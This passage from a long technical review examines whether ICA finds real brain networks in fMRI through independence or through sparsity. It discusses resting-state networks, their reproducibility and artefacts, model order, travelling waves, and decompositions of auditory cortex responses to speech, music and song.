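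But the experiment can't separate sparsity from heavy tails. Default Infomax is designed for super-Gaussian maps, so it fits the disk region badly. This could also explain why the size of the region affected Infomax slightly more than FastICA, which can handle sub-Gaussian sources. A larger region also gives both algorithms more voxels to estimate the distributions from. Real responses vary in strength and contain noise, so the kurtosis of the real maps would be less extreme than in the table.

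The accuracy measure may also have missed some of the errors caused by dependence. The researchers scored components by how well they separated voxels that responded to a wedge from those that didn't, at every possible threshold. ICA can make two similar maps with a correlation of 0.31 uncorrelated by subtracting about 16% of each map from the other. In the first component, voxels that respond to both wedges would then have a value of 0.84, those that respond only to the first wedge would have 1, and those that respond only to the second would have −0.16. This component would get a perfect score, even though its values are wrong wherever the second wedge is active.

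Running a flexible algorithm on the disk region would be a better test, because it could fit sub-Gaussian maps. If it did well at position 100 and worse at the other positions, this would be good evidence that independence matters. Daubechies and colleagues mention that a flexible algorithm did less well than FastICA and Infomax in their fMRI experiments. Calhoun and colleagues object that the paper presents no evidence for this, and cite other work in which flexible algorithms outperformed both on fMRI data. They attribute the popularity of FastICA and Infomax largely to their availability in standard software.

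Whichever explanation is correct, neither paper shows that the brain's networks are independent. In the 2013 simulations, the researchers generated independent maps. In the wedge experiment, the experimenters placed the wedges so that the responses would be approximately independent. A volunteer's networks during rest or a complex task could overlap by any amount.

### Sparse relative to which value?

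The very large box is the least sparse of the four only if we measure sparsity from the background. About 95% of its voxels have values centred on 2, and the rest have values centred on −1. If we take 2 as the baseline instead, only about 5% of the voxels are exceptions, the same proportion as in the small box.

ICA doesn't distinguish between an on/off map with 5% of its voxels active and a map with the other 95% active, because it subtracts the mean and leaves the sign undetermined. Subtracting the mean gives values of 0.95 and −0.05 for the first map and 0.05 and −0.95 for the second, so the second map is the first multiplied by −1. Both maps therefore have the same kurtosis, 15.

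Calhoun and colleagues discuss this point, calculating sparsity from three different baselines and noting that fMRI researchers usually subtract the mean before running ICA. The point still weakens their most striking counterexample. Success with the very large box shows that ICA does not need most voxels to be inactive, but default Infomax may still need most of them to be near a single value. The large box is a better test because its two groups of voxels are about the same size, and default Infomax failed on it.

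The choice of baseline matters in real scans too. Suppose a slow drift in the scanner raises the signal in all but a few voxels. Its map would be dense if values were measured from zero, but sparse if they were measured from the typical rise. ICA could find this map as easily as the map of a small network. A method that penalises nonzero values would treat the two maps differently unless the analyst subtracted the mean first.

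### From heavy tails to an ℓ1 penalty

The link between ICA and sparsity also has a mathematical basis. Suppose the data are AS plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and that we expect each value s in the maps to follow the distribution

p(s) = C e^(−α|s|),

where C is a constant and α sets the width. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and an excess kurtosis of 3. The most probable maps are found by multiplying the probability of the noise by the probability of the map values. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign turns this into the problem of minimising

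Σ(X − AS)² / (2σ²) + αΣ|s|.

The left-hand term measures how badly the maps fit the data. The right-hand term is the ℓ1 norm of the maps, the sum of their absolute values. It penalizes dense maps, and it comes from the prior expectation of heavy tails. The weights in A need a fixed scale, since otherwise the algorithm could reduce the penalty by shrinking the maps and enlarging the weights.

The ℓ1 penalty can favour one rotation over others that fit the data equally well. Suppose a voxel has a value of 1 in one map and 0 in another. After a rotation of 45 degrees, it has an absolute value of about 0.71 in both. The squares still add up to 1, but the absolute values add up to about 1.41 instead of 1. The penalty is therefore lower when the voxel belongs to only one map.

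Infomax has a similar preference. With its standard curve, it looks for the outputs that would be most probable if every value followed the logistic distribution. The cost of an output value y is then

|y| + 2 log(1 + e^(−|y|)),

which is 1.63 when y is 1 and 5.01 when y is 5. For large values the cost is almost identical to the ℓ1 penalty. FastICA, when it maximises kurtosis, rewards the sum of fourth powers, which is 1 for the voxel before the rotation and 0.5 after it. But for sub-Gaussian sources FastICA minimises the kurtosis instead, which reverses the preference. Its bias towards sparse maps therefore depends on the data.

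Daubechies and colleagues suggested that this connection may explain why both algorithms are good at finding sparse components. *ICA-based sparse feature recovery from fMRI datasets* (2010) goes further and describes ICA as a form of sparse coding when the sources are sparse. Some of ICA's defenders, including Tülay Adalı, who co-wrote the 2013 reply, accept part of the argument. *Enhancing ICA Performance by Exploiting Sparsity* (Boukouvalas, Levin-Schwartz and Adalı, 2016) links the popularity of Infomax to the fact that it favours sparse sources, which are common in spatial fMRI maps.

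However, ICA does not usually produce maps with many exact zeros, because it chooses a rotation of the whitened data, and a rotation can rarely remove the small values that noise leaves in every voxel. *Efficient Brain Network Estimation with Sparse ICA in Non-Human Primate Neuroimaging* (2025) describes the usual maps as dense, with many small values that analysts later remove with a threshold. Dictionary learning instead fits a set of patterns to the data while directly penalizing dense patterns or weights. According to *Machine learning for neuroimaging with scikit-learn*, dictionary learning with an ℓ1 penalty on the maps gives more compact components than ICA.

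### Adding sparsity to ICA

If independence and sparsity were equivalent in practice, adding an explicit sparsity penalty to ICA should make little difference. Boukouvalas and colleagues tested this by adding an ℓ1 term of adjustable strength to ICA-EBM. In their first simulation, they mixed 20 sources of 1,000 samples each and varied the sources' sparsity. When the sources were very sparse, the penalized version separated them more accurately than ordinary ICA-EBM or Infomax. As the sources became less sparse, ordinary ICA-EBM became more accurate than the penalized version.

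The penalty therefore provides information that ICA-EBM doesn't fully extract from a limited sample, but it makes the results worse when the sources aren't sparse enough. The researchers then simulated fMRI data from ten people, with 20 maps and 260 time points. When the noise was strongest, the sparse version's maps matched the true ones almost twice as well as those of the other algorithms. But the researchers had chosen the strength of the penalty using noiseless versions of the data, which aren't available for a real scan.

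A later chapter on the same problem, in *Development of ICA and IVA Algorithms with Application to Medical Image Analysis* (2018), also simulated less sparse maps and overlapping maps. It concludes that a carefully chosen balance between independence and sparsity improves the results in some of these situations. An analyst with real data has to choose that balance without knowing which situation applies.

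### Overlap as a test

If ICA found networks purely through sparsity, overlap between networks should harm it no more than it harms methods that look for sparsity directly. *Experimental Comparisons of Sparse Dictionary Learning and Independent Component Analysis* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2019) compared four versions of ICA with three versions of sparse dictionary learning on artificial fMRI data with known networks. ICA did slightly better when the networks overlapped little. With moderate or severe overlap, dictionary learning did significantly better, and its accuracy stayed high at every level of overlap.

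ICA's independence assumption therefore affects the result. Whitening is a likely reason, because it forces the ICA maps to be uncorrelated before the algorithm searches for heavy tails, which dictionary learning doesn't require. However, the simulated networks were sparse enough for dictionary learning to succeed, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would work on networks that are both overlapping and dense.

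Some evidence also comes from real scans. *A Parcellation Based Nonparametric Algorithm for Independent Component Analysis* summarises earlier work by Vince Calhoun and others on fMRI during tasks, in which ICA succeeded when the signals were only weakly correlated but could fail when they were highly dependent. This fits the textbook account, still given in *A review of decomposition methods for brain states estimation*, that ICA performs well when its independence assumptions hold.

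Comparisons on ordinary scans are harder to interpret, because nobody knows the true sources. *The role of diversity in data‐driven analysis of multi‐subject fMRI data* applied four ICA algorithms and one dictionary-learning algorithm to scans of people with schizophrenia and healthy volunteers, and compared the results by the frequencies in the time courses and the connections between networks, among other measures. No algorithm was best on every measure, and Infomax was not the best on any. Its assumption about the shape of the sources may be too narrow for real data, as it was for the medium and large boxes. However, these measures can't show which algorithm's maps were closest to the true ones.

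## Do the components match known brain networks, and are they stable?

Nobody knows the true sources in ordinary scans, so researchers judge ICA components by whether they reappear in new people and whether they match networks found in other ways. About ten large components do well on both tests. But noise components also reappear in new people, and the number of networks found depends on how many components the analyst requests.

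### Networks in people at rest

In 1995 Bharat Biswal and colleagues reported that fMRI signals from separate parts of the motor cortex fluctuate together while people lie still. According to *Brain network mapping and glioma pathophysiology*, many of Biswal's colleagues suspected an artefact. Biswal then ruled out blood vessels, head movement and breathing as the main causes, and researchers gradually accepted that the correlations could reflect connections between neurons.

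Biswal's method finds voxels whose activity correlates with that of one chosen region, called a seed. ICA needs no seed. *Investigations into resting-state connectivity using independent component analysis* (Beckmann, DeLuca and colleagues, 2005) used ICA to describe eight resting networks whose maps looked very similar across people.

Damoiseaux, Rombouts and colleagues (2006), in *Consistent resting-state networks across healthy subjects*, tested how consistent these networks are across people. They used tensor ICA to analyse 20 resting scans jointly, which gives each component one map, one time course and a separate strength in each scan. To see how much the maps varied, they made 100 bootstrap samples by picking scans at random from the original set, with repeats allowed. Ten patterns looked functionally relevant, covering regions involved in movement, vision, hearing, memory and executive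 control, along with the default mode network.

This is good evidence that the maps don't depend on one or two unusual people. But a standard bootstrap sample of 20 contains about 13 of the original 20 scans, so any two samples share many scans, and the test is easier to pass than one using new people. The tensor model is also not well suited to resting scans. Li, Eloyan and colleagues (2012) point out in *Analysis of Group ICA-Based Connectivity Measures from fMRI* that it assumes the same time courses in everyone and may work poorly when they differ, as they would in people thinking their own thoughts.

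### Ten networks at rest and at work

Smith, Fox and colleagues (2009), in *Correspondence of the brain's functional architecture during activation and rest*, compared resting networks with the regions that tasks activate. For the tasks they used BrainMap, a database of published fMRI and PET experiments, and they ran ICA separately on each data set:

| | Resting scans | BrainMap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 36 | 29,671 |
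| Each row of X | One image from a six-minute scan | One activation map from an experiment |
| Number of activation maps | | 7,342, from over 1,600 articles |
| Each column of A | A network's activity over time | How strongly each experiment involves a network |

BrainMap stores only the peak coordinates of each activation map, so the researchers rebuilt the maps by placing a blurred spot, 12 mm wide, at every peak.

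When both datasets were split into 20 components, ten from the resting scans had a clear partner in BrainMap. The correlations between partners ranged from 0.25 to 0.79, with a mean of 0.53. Even the weakest was far above chance after the researchers corrected for the smoothness of the maps and the number of possible pairs. But the matches are fairly loose. Two maps with a correlation of 0.53 share 28% of their variance, and two with a correlation of 0.25 share only 6%. Some of the mismatch must come from the rebuilt maps, which contain less spatial detail than real ones.

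The ten pairs consist of three visual networks, the default mode network, the cerebellum, a sensorimotor network, an auditory network, an executive control network, and two frontoparietal networks that roughly mirror each other. Smith and colleagues looked up which kinds of experiment involved each network most. The auditory network was associated with listening and speech, and the sensorimotor network with movement and touch. Of the two frontoparietal networks, the one that includes Broca's and Wernicke's areas was associated with language, and the other with pain. ICA was not given the type of task, so these associations are separate evidence that the components have different functions. They are weaker evidence about what each function is, because one region can take part in many tasks.

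The other ten components in each set were artefacts or harder to interpret. Leaving out the artefacts, Smith and colleagues estimate that at least two thirds of the networks matched. They describe the unmatched ones as mostly "different linear combinations of each other". In terms of X = AS, the two analyses found much the same space of maps but different axes within it, which is the ambiguity that ICA is supposed to remove. Because the two data sets gave different individual patterns for about a third of the networks, the paper's conclusion that the resting brain uses the "full repertoire" of task networks is too strong.

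### Could ICA have produced the match?

PCA reduced both data sets to 20 dimensions, and ICA then searched each for independent maps. If two real networks overlap more than expected by chance, ICA changes their maps to remove the correlation, and it would do so in much the same way in both data sets. The components would then match across the data sets but differ from the real networks.

However, ICA could hardly have created the match from nothing, because one table's rows are moments of rest and the other's are contrasts between tasks. Heartbeats and scanner drift mostly cancel out when an experimenter compares two conditions, so they are unlikely to explain why a resting component matches one in BrainMap. But both data sets come from brains with the same anatomy and similar blood vessels, and most of the measurements rely on blood flow.

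*Replication of Resting State-Task Network Correspondence* repeated the comparison with scans from the Human Connectome Project and found all ten pairs again. It used each person's full activation maps instead of blurred spots, which removes one weakness of the original study, but it again used ICA on both the resting-state and task data.

Methods that don't assume independence answer the objection more directly. Moussa, Steen and colleagues (2012), in *Consistency of Network Modules in Resting-State fMRI Connectome Data*, built a graph for each of 194 resting people, linking voxels with correlated activity, and divided each graph into modules with many internal links. Some modules were consistent across people and comparable to ICA networks. Wang, Wu and Hong (2022), in *Extracting default mode network based on graph neural network*, extracted the default mode network from the scans of 84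 people with seed correlation, ICA, dictionary learning and a graph neural network. They preferred the graph neural network because its regions were clearer, but seed correlation also found the network, so finding it does not depend on assuming independence.

The existence and rough location of the main networks therefore seem secure. Their exact borders are less certain, as is whether two overlapping regions count as one network or two, because the methods differ most on these points.

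### Repeated runs and repeated scans

ICA algorithms start from a random point and can finish in different places. ICASSO, a program that Johan Himberg and colleagues introduced in 2004, runs the algorithm many times and groups similar components from different runs into clusters. It measures the similarity of two components by the absolute value of their correlation, and gives each cluster the score

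Iq = (average similarity within the cluster) − (average similarity to components outside it).

If the versions of a component have an average correlation of 0.97 with one another and 0.05 with everything else, its score is the difference, 0.92. A component that changes with every run scores near zero.

Allen, Erhardt and colleagues (2011), in *A Baseline for the Multivariate Comparison of Resting-State Networks*, ran Infomax 20 times on resting scans from 603 people, asking for 75 components. Most of the networks they kept scored 0.9 or higher, and the highest scores were 0.98. Not every kind of decomposition is this consistent. In 2025 Paulo and Belrose found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often learn different features. But ICASSO reruns the algorithm on the same scans, so a high score shows only that the answer doesn't depend on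 the starting point. Other checks vary the people or the day:

| Check | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Starting point | Scans, processing, assumptions |
| Split halves | People | Scanner, processing, assumptions |
| Test and retest | Day of the scan | Each person's brain and blood vessels, processing, assumptions |

Earlier work that Allen and colleagues cite found moderate to high agreement between tests and retests. The networks are also similar across laboratories. *An integrated resource for functional and structural connectivity of the marmoset brain* reports 15 networks in awake marmosets (small monkeys), with similar maps in two separate data sets.

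Group results hide variation between individuals. *Establishing an acquisition and processing protocol for resting state networks*, a small case series, ran ICA on healthy people one at a time. It found a recognisable default mode network in everyone, but an auditory network in only 70% and a lateral visual network in only 60%. The others probably had these networks too, but a single scan on an older, weaker type of scanner contained too little data for ICA to isolate the weaker networks.

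None of the checks in the table changes the method's assumptions, so they can all miss repeatable errors like those ICA produced in Harrison and colleagues' simulations.

### Noise that comes back

Noise can pass all of these checks because much of it occurs in consistent locations. When a head moves slightly, the largest changes in signal occur at the edge of the brain, where a voxel can switch between tissue and fluid. Each heartbeat makes the large arteries pulse, and these arteries lie in about the same place in everyone. A component that reflects head motion or arterial pulsing will therefore reappear in new people and in a second scan.

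Researchers usually identify noise by its location and frequencies. Allen and colleagues had four people rate every component from 0 (certainly an artefact) to 1 (certainly a network). The raters expected a network to peak in grey matter, where the cell bodies of neurons are, and to overlap little with blood vessels, fluid-filled spaces or regions prone to movement artefacts. They also expected its time course to consist mainly of slow fluctuations. To count as a network, a component needed a total score of at least 3 and no zeros.

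Frequency alone can mislead. If a heart beats 63 times a minute and the scanner takes an image every two seconds, the heart beats 2.1 times between images, so each image shows the pulse a tenth of a cycle further along than the last. In the data, the pulse looks like a slow wave that repeats every 20 seconds, well within the frequency range where researchers look for networks.

The share of components that analysts discard varies widely. *ICN_Atlas*, a tool for describing activation maps in terms of known networks, includes a BrainMap decomposition, which gives a second count for that database:

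| Analysis | Components | Kept as networks or free of artefact | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest, Smith and colleagues | 70 | About 45 | 36% |
| Rest, Allen and colleagues | 75 | 28 | 63% |
| Rest, temporal functional modes (2012) | 200 | 142 | 29% |
| BrainMap, Smith and colleagues | 70 | About 60 | 14% |
| BrainMap, *ICN_Atlas* | 70 | 65 | 7% |

BrainMap gives fewer artefacts because experimenters have already averaged and tested its maps. The resting figures of 36% and 63% differ partly because Allen and colleagues were stricter, and also left out components that seemed to mix a network with noise. They rejected one such component, which linked the frontal lobe to the opposite side of the cerebellum, because of head movement, although they accepted its mirror image. They acknowledge that their 28 networks don't cover the whole brain.

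Discarding the noisy components doesn't remove all the noise. When Allen and colleagues studied how the accepted networks varied with age and sex, measures of head movement explained significant variation in most of their models. A group that moves more, such as children or patients, could therefore seem to have different networks.

Selection also affects the claim that ICA components match known networks, because raters keep components that look the way they expect a network to look. In *Automatic selection of resting-state networks with functional magnetic resonance imaging*, Storti, Formaggio and colleagues (2013) automated the choice by searching for regions already known to serve movement, vision, hearing and other functions. This is practical for a clinic, but it means that finding a resemblance between the selected components and known networks is no longer a discovery. The match with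 BrainMap is better evidence, because Smith and colleagues paired the maps by their correlation.

### How many networks are there?

The networks found depend on the model order, which is the number of components requested. Early studies that requested about 25 to 40 components typically reported 10 to 12 networks in the cortex. In 2009 Vesa Kiviniemi and colleagues used a higher model order and identified 42. The default mode network was one of Smith and colleagues' 20 components but was split across four of Allen and colleagues' 75. *Group-ICA Model Order Highlights Patterns of Functional Brain Connectivity* (Abou Elseoud, Littow and colleagues, 2011) likewise reports that model order significantly affects the shape of networks and how they divide into smaller ones.

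The splitting begins in the PCA step. Suppose the left and right motor areas have maps of equal size that don't overlap, and time courses with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. PCA turns them into a pattern in which both sides rise together, with variance 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and a second in which they differ, with variance 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the analyst requests few components, PCA discards the second pattern, and ICA can only return a single network with two sides. If the analyst requests more, PCA keeps both patterns, and ICA can rotate them into a left area and a right area. Both results describe the data correctly, because the two sides usually act together but sometimes act apart.

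In real data the splits often follow known anatomy. When Smith and colleagues increased the number of components from 20 to 70, the three visual networks split into eight, including one for V5, an area that responds to motion. The sensorimotor network split into left and right halves, each grouped with the opposite side of the cerebellum, to which nerve fibres connect it. It split the same way in BrainMap. Random splitting would not produce this agreement, so these smaller components are good candidates for units too.

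However, networks didn't always split at the same number of components in the two data sets. In the resting scans, one visual network had already split into parts for the upper and lower halves of the visual field at 70 components, but in BrainMap this happened only at 100. The same number of components can therefore give different levels of detail in different data. The components also don't form a strict tree, because ICA computes each decomposition separately, without guaranteeing that the 70 components fit inside the 20.

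Statistical formulas can estimate how many components to use by weighing the quality of the fit against the number of components. Chen, Ross and colleagues (2010) warn in *A new approach to estimating the signal dimension* that existing estimates tend to be too high, especially when researchers join scans from several people. One cause is that neighbouring voxels have similar signals, so a formula that counts them as separate evidence will include patterns that are too weak to trust. Even a perfect formula would only give the number of components the data can support, and a longer or cleaner scan of the same brain would support more.

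There is no established correct number of components. Ray, McKay and colleagues (2013), in *ICA model order selection of task co-activation networks*, note that researchers typically use from 20 to 100, which makes their results hard to compare. A claim that the brain has ten networks therefore depends on the level of detail chosen, just as the number of regions in a country depends on whether one counts provinces or districts.

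### Three moving patterns

A more basic challenge concerns the idea of a fixed map. In X = AS, each component has one map, and all its voxels rise and fall at the same moment. Suppose instead that activity travels across the cortex as a wave, so that the signal at position x and time t is

cos(ωt − kx) = cos(kx) cos(ωt) + sin(kx) sin(ωt).

One process now needs two maps, cos(kx) and sin(kx), each with its own time course. If the wave repeats every 20 seconds and reaches region B five seconds after region A, their time courses have a correlation of zero, so the two regions look like parts of unrelated networks. If it reaches region C ten seconds after A, the time courses of A and C have a correlation of −1, and the two regions look like parts of opposing networks.

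*A Parsimonious Description of Global Functional Brain Organization in Three Spatiotemporal Patterns* (Bolt, Nomi and colleagues, 2022) argues that much of what researchers have reported about the resting brain comes from three patterns that mix standing and travelling waves. These findings include the large-scale gradients, the opposition between the default mode network and regions active during tasks, the average signal of the whole brain, the order in which regions become active, and the network structure of resting correlations.

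Their main tool was complex PCA, which pairs each voxel's time course with a copy shifted by a quarter of a cycle, stored as the imaginary part of a complex number, and then runs PCA. As *The effects of locus coeruleus optogenetic stimulation on global spatiotemporal patterns* explains, each component then records both how strongly a region takes part and how far it lags behind the others. A travelling wave therefore takes up one component instead of two.

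Complex PCA has the same problems as ordinary PCA. On the ring of random numbers, sine and cosine waves of the same frequency had equal eigenvalues, so complex PCA could combine them into a wave that travels in either direction, although nothing in those data moves. Any claim about travelling waves therefore needs a comparison with equally smooth noise, or evidence from another method. *Beyond noise to function* provides some evidence from another method. It reports that the first of the three patterns agrees well with maps of the order in which regions become active. Researchers compute these maps from the delay between each pair of regions, without using PCA.

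The same paper describes the first pattern's time course as statistically indistinguishable from the whole-brain average signal, which may follow changes in arousal. The pattern could be a true source of the signal without being a network with a particular function. A wave of arousal sweeping across the cortex would make regions fluctuate together even if they share no task, and ICA may return some of these groups as networks. *Hemodynamic cortical ripples through cyclicity analysis* describes resting networks as becoming active in a specific order, as they would if a wave passed over them.

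However, the three patterns can't replace the smaller networks. They account for the largest fluctuations, but a functional unit can produce small ones, as the task component did in McKeown and colleagues' experiments. The waves also don't explain why particular components match particular kinds of task in BrainMap. The waves are a stronger challenge to the default mode network and its apparent opposite than to an area such as V5, because Bolt and colleagues attribute the relationship between those two networks to the waves.

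BOLD scans can't settle whether the waves are in the neurons, because they could instead come from blood reaching some regions later than others. *Global spatiotemporal synchronizing structures of spontaneous neural activities in different cell types* avoids this problem by using calcium imaging, in which active neurons glow more brightly, in mice. Complex PCA of these signals gave standing and travelling waves across the cortex, which delays in blood flow can't explain. But this is only partial support, because the analysis assumes that the signals are sums of such waves, and findings in mice may not apply to human resting networks.

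### Names and templates

Researchers can't compare networks reliably if they use different names for the same map or the same name for different maps. *A network correspondence toolbox for quantitative evaluation of novel neuroimaging results* describes naming as often ad hoc and offers software that measures how much a new map overlaps with existing atlases.

The Organization for Human Brain Mapping, a professional society, has backed a committee on naming brain networks since 2020. The committee surveyed current practice and published the results in *Controversies and progress on standardization of large-scale brain network nomenclature*, by Uddin and colleagues (2023). A few familiar names, such as the default mode network, dominated the answers, but respondents disagreed on others. The committee recommended minimum standards for reporting rather than an official list of names. It identified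 several obstacles to standardization, including the choice of scale, differences between people, and networks that change over time. These are disagreements about what the networks are, so new names would not resolve them.

Many researchers now avoid the problem by starting from a fixed set of maps. *Early cerebral amyloid angiopathy-related pathology is associated with localized functional brain connectivity*, a recent study of a disease of the brain's blood vessels, still uses the ten maps from 2009 because ICA gives slightly different components each time it runs. A shared template lets researchers compare people, but it also fixes the number and layout of the networks in advance. If someone's auditory network lies a centimetre from its place in the template, the analysis may record a normal network as weak.

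Newer templates include more than one scale. *Spatiotemporal Network Dynamics Reveal Alzheimer’s Disease Progression* uses NeuroMark 2.2, which sorts its networks into seven domains and fourteen subdomains, so an analyst can work with broad systems or their parts. The study searches the networks' time courses for patterns that move from one network to another, which combines the two views of the resting brain. But each network has only one time course, so the analysis would miss a wave that travels within a network.

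## Which assumption gives components that predict something new?

Prediction is a harder test of a component than reproducibility, because the component must predict something that wasn't used to find it, such as what a volunteer was doing at a given moment or how the brain will respond to a new sound. Xie and colleagues compared independence, non-negativity and sparsity by how well the resulting components predicted what people were doing.

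### Limiting how many networks a voxel can join

Two forms of dictionary learning imposed sparsity by restricting how many maps each voxel takes part in. K-SVD sets a hard limit, here eight maps per voxel. ℓ1-regularised learning has no fixed limit but adds a penalty to the squared error, equal to β times the sum of the maps' absolute values.

Both algorithms alternate between finding sparse values for each voxel and improving the time courses. The penalty creates zeros by shrinking the voxel values. With a single time course whose squared values sum to 1, the best value for a voxel without the penalty is c, the sum over time points of the time course multiplied by the voxel's signal. The penalty moves that value β/2 closer to zero, or to exactly zero if c is within β/2 of zero. If β is 0.4, a voxel with c = 1 gets 0.8, and a voxel with c = 0.15 gets zero.

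### Watching, listening or resting

The data were 304 scans of 51 people, who watched videos, heard audio cues and rested during an experiment designed to provoke a craving for nicotine. Xie and colleagues decomposed each scan separately, into 20 or 50 components. The weights in A then gave them 20 or 50 numbers for each time point, and a classifier used these numbers to predict whether the person was watching, listening or resting. They tried two standard classifiers, a support vector machine (SVM) and a random forest. By their estimate, guessing would be right 50% of the time:

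| Accuracy | 20 components, SVM | 20 components, random forest | 50 components, SVM | 50 components, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-regularised learning | 74% | 71% | 75% | 69% |
| K-SVD | 70% | 73% | 75% | 77% |
| FastICA | 67% | 72% | 73% | 75% |
| ICA-EBM | 66% | 71% | 72% | 74% |
| JADE (another form of ICA) | 66% | 69% | 70% | 72% |
| Infomax | 64% | 67% | 59% | 59% |
| NMF, projected gradients | 63% | 63% | 66% | 64% |
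| NMF, alternating least squares | 63% | 63% | 60% | 62% |

With the SVM, ℓ1-regularised learning consistently beat all four forms of ICA, which is the paper's headline result. But with a random forest and 50 components, three of the four forms of ICA beat it by three to six percentage points. K-SVD did well with both classifiers. NMF usually came last, although Infomax did worse with 50 components.

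The disagreement between the classifiers matters because only the random forest depends strongly on which individual components the algorithm found. The SVM compares time points by the distance between their lists of weights. A rotation leaves these distances unchanged, so two decompositions that differ only by a rotation would get the same score, as long as the weights aren't rescaled afterwards. A random forest splits the data on one weight at a time, so the choice of axes affects its accuracy. The ℓ1 method's lead over ICA disappears with the random forest, which is the better test for a wrong rotation.

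Even if one method had clearly been the most accurate, that would have been only indirect evidence of real units. Xie and colleagues say that comparing accuracies can "neither validate nor invalidate any specific hypothesis", since nobody knows the true networks. A classifier can use anything that changes with the task, including head movement. The test images were also not very different from the training images. The random forest tested each image with decision trees that were not trained on it, but most of those trees were trained on an image taken 2.5 seconds earlier or later, when the BOLD signal was nearly the same.

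Xie and colleagues suggest that sparse maps may also do well partly because they leave out noise, an advantage unrelated to how the brain works. Sparser maps gave higher accuracy even after the team adjusted for differences between algorithms. But sparsity no longer predicted accuracy once they adjusted for how strongly the maps covered different tissues, including the fluid in and around the brain, where any signal is noise. After the same adjustment, one version of NMF was more accurate than FastICA.

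NMF's maps looked like anatomical images, with brightness that varied by tissue type. This could happen if the fit mostly reproduced the constant baseline and also lost the negative BOLD responses.

In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the better method depended on how much the networks overlapped. This and the random-forest results suggest that sparsity is a better assumption in some conditions but not in general.

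### Six components from 165 sounds

Knowing only whether someone was watching, listening or resting allows few tests of a component. In *Distinct Cortical Pathways for Music and Speech Revealed by Hypothesis-Free Voxel Decomposition*, Norman-Haignere, Kanwisher and McDermott (2015) made many more possible by playing 165 everyday sounds, such as a dog barking, a toilet flushing and a pop song, to ten people and measuring the response of each voxel in the auditory cortex. Their table had one row per sound and 11,065 columns, one for each voxel in each person. Each column of A was therefore a component's response profile, showing how strongly it responded to each sound.

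A variant of ICA selected among the possible decompositions by searching for maps with strongly non-Gaussian values. A second algorithm, which assumed a particular skewed distribution for the map values, gave very similar components. Six components explained more than 80% of the repeatable variance, and adding more worsened predictions of held-out data.

Four of the components each responded most strongly to a simple property of sound: low frequencies, high frequencies, rapid changes over time, or pitch. The fifth responded to speech. All the volunteers were native English speakers, but it responded at least as strongly to foreign languages as to English, so it did not depend on understanding the words. The sixth responded to music. Of the 30 sounds that produced its strongest responses, listeners had classed 28 as music, and the other two were wind chimes and a ringtone.

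The algorithm used no information about the sounds or the positions of the voxels. An arbitrary rotation would be unlikely to line up so well with the sound categories, so this alignment is evidence that the algorithm's axes are meaningful.

### Scrambled speech and music

If the components respond to the structure of speech and music, they should respond less when that structure is missing. To test this prediction, the researchers cut recordings into short segments and reordered them, which keeps the local sound but destroys longer patterns such as words and melodies. They played the reordered recordings to volunteers from the first experiment and used the voxel weights they had already found to work out each component's response.

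The speech component responded less to scrambled speech than to intact speech, and the music component responded less to scrambled music. Scrambling hardly changed the responses of the other four. The prediction could have failed, and the new sounds were not used to choose the components.

However, this experiment can't rule out a rotation. If we mixed the speech and music components equally, each mixture would respond to both categories and weaken when either was scrambled. The mixtures would describe the new data exactly as well as the original pair.

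Single-voxel data did not resolve the question either, because raw voxel responses were only weakly selective for music. In the voxels with the most significant weights on the music component, that component made up only 49% of the total weight on average, and the pitch component another 20%. In the corresponding voxels for speech, the speech component made up 70%. The claim that a distinct population of neurons responds to music therefore relied heavily on the decomposition.

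Norman-Haignere and colleagues checked the assumption that the sources are non-Gaussian. In data they had set aside, the map values of all six components were more skewed and heavier-tailed than a Gaussian. Mixing Gaussian sources could not produce this. They suggest that this is because neurons with similar preferences cluster together, so each population contributes strongly to only a few voxels. The result supports assuming non-Gaussian sources, but it does not show that the maps are independent.

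### The same sounds heard through electrodes

*Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations* (Norman-Haignere and McDermott, 2018), a later study from the same laboratory, applied the six components to new natural sounds and to synthetic sounds matched to them, using participants from the earlier experiment. In 2021, Dana Boebinger and colleagues, also from that laboratory, found the music component again in new people and reported that it does not depend on musical training.

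The most informative test recorded the brain's electrical activity directly. In *A neural population selective for song in human auditory cortex*, Norman-Haignere, Feather and colleagues (2022) played the same 165 sounds to 15 patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Blood flow can't distort these recordings, and each electrode picks up a smaller group of neurons than a voxel does. The researchers analysed 272 electrodes that responded reliably to sound.

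They also changed the assumptions. They required both the responses and the weights to be non-negative, because sounds nearly always raised activity above its level in silence, and favoured responses that were sparse and smooth over time. This gave ten reliable components, including two for speech and one for music. Ordinary NMF gave similar results. Non-negativity therefore worked well on these data, which satisfied it, although it had done poorly on Xie and colleagues' scans.

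The decomposition also found a component that nobody had predicted, which responded almost exclusively to music with singing. Its response to singing was greater than its responses to speech and instrumental music added together, so it was not just a combination of speech and music.

Individual electrodes provided the evidence that the fMRI experiments lacked, because no choice of rotation can change what an electrode recorded. The researchers selected electrodes using part of the data and confirmed their preferences in the rest:

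| Preferred sound | Electrodes | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 173 | 14 |
| Music | 11 | 4 |
| Song | 7 | 3 |

The numbers for music and song are small, but they show that these preferences are not artifacts of the decomposition. When the researchers removed the seven song electrodes and repeated the analysis, they found almost the same song component in the remaining electrodes.

They also tested whether simple acoustic properties could explain the components. In ten of the patients, they compared 36 new natural sounds with synthetic versions that had similar frequencies and patterns of change over time. The speech, music and song components responded much more weakly to the synthetic versions.

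The decomposition still made mistakes. Its music component also responded moderately to speech, but when the researchers used the sound categories to search for a music component, they found one that did not. When they left out the data from the three patients with song electrodes, the decomposition no longer found a song component, although the search using categories still did. A source can therefore be present in the data even when the statistical assumptions are too weak to find it.

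The 2015 music component may itself have been a mixture. The electrode components could reproduce over 95% of the repeatable variance in the fMRI speech and music components, but the fMRI components could not reproduce the electrode song component. If fMRI can't separate song from other music, decomposing the scans may combine two populations into one component.

Another set of electrode recordings, from 18 patients, suggests that speech and music are less separate. *Speech and music recruit frequency-specific distributed and overlapping cortical networks* found that most regions responded to both. But it counted a region as selective in a patient only if every responding electrode there had the same selectivity, so a region with a few music-selective electrodes among others would count as shared. The two sets of results are compatible if small music-selective populations lie within regions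 that respond to both.

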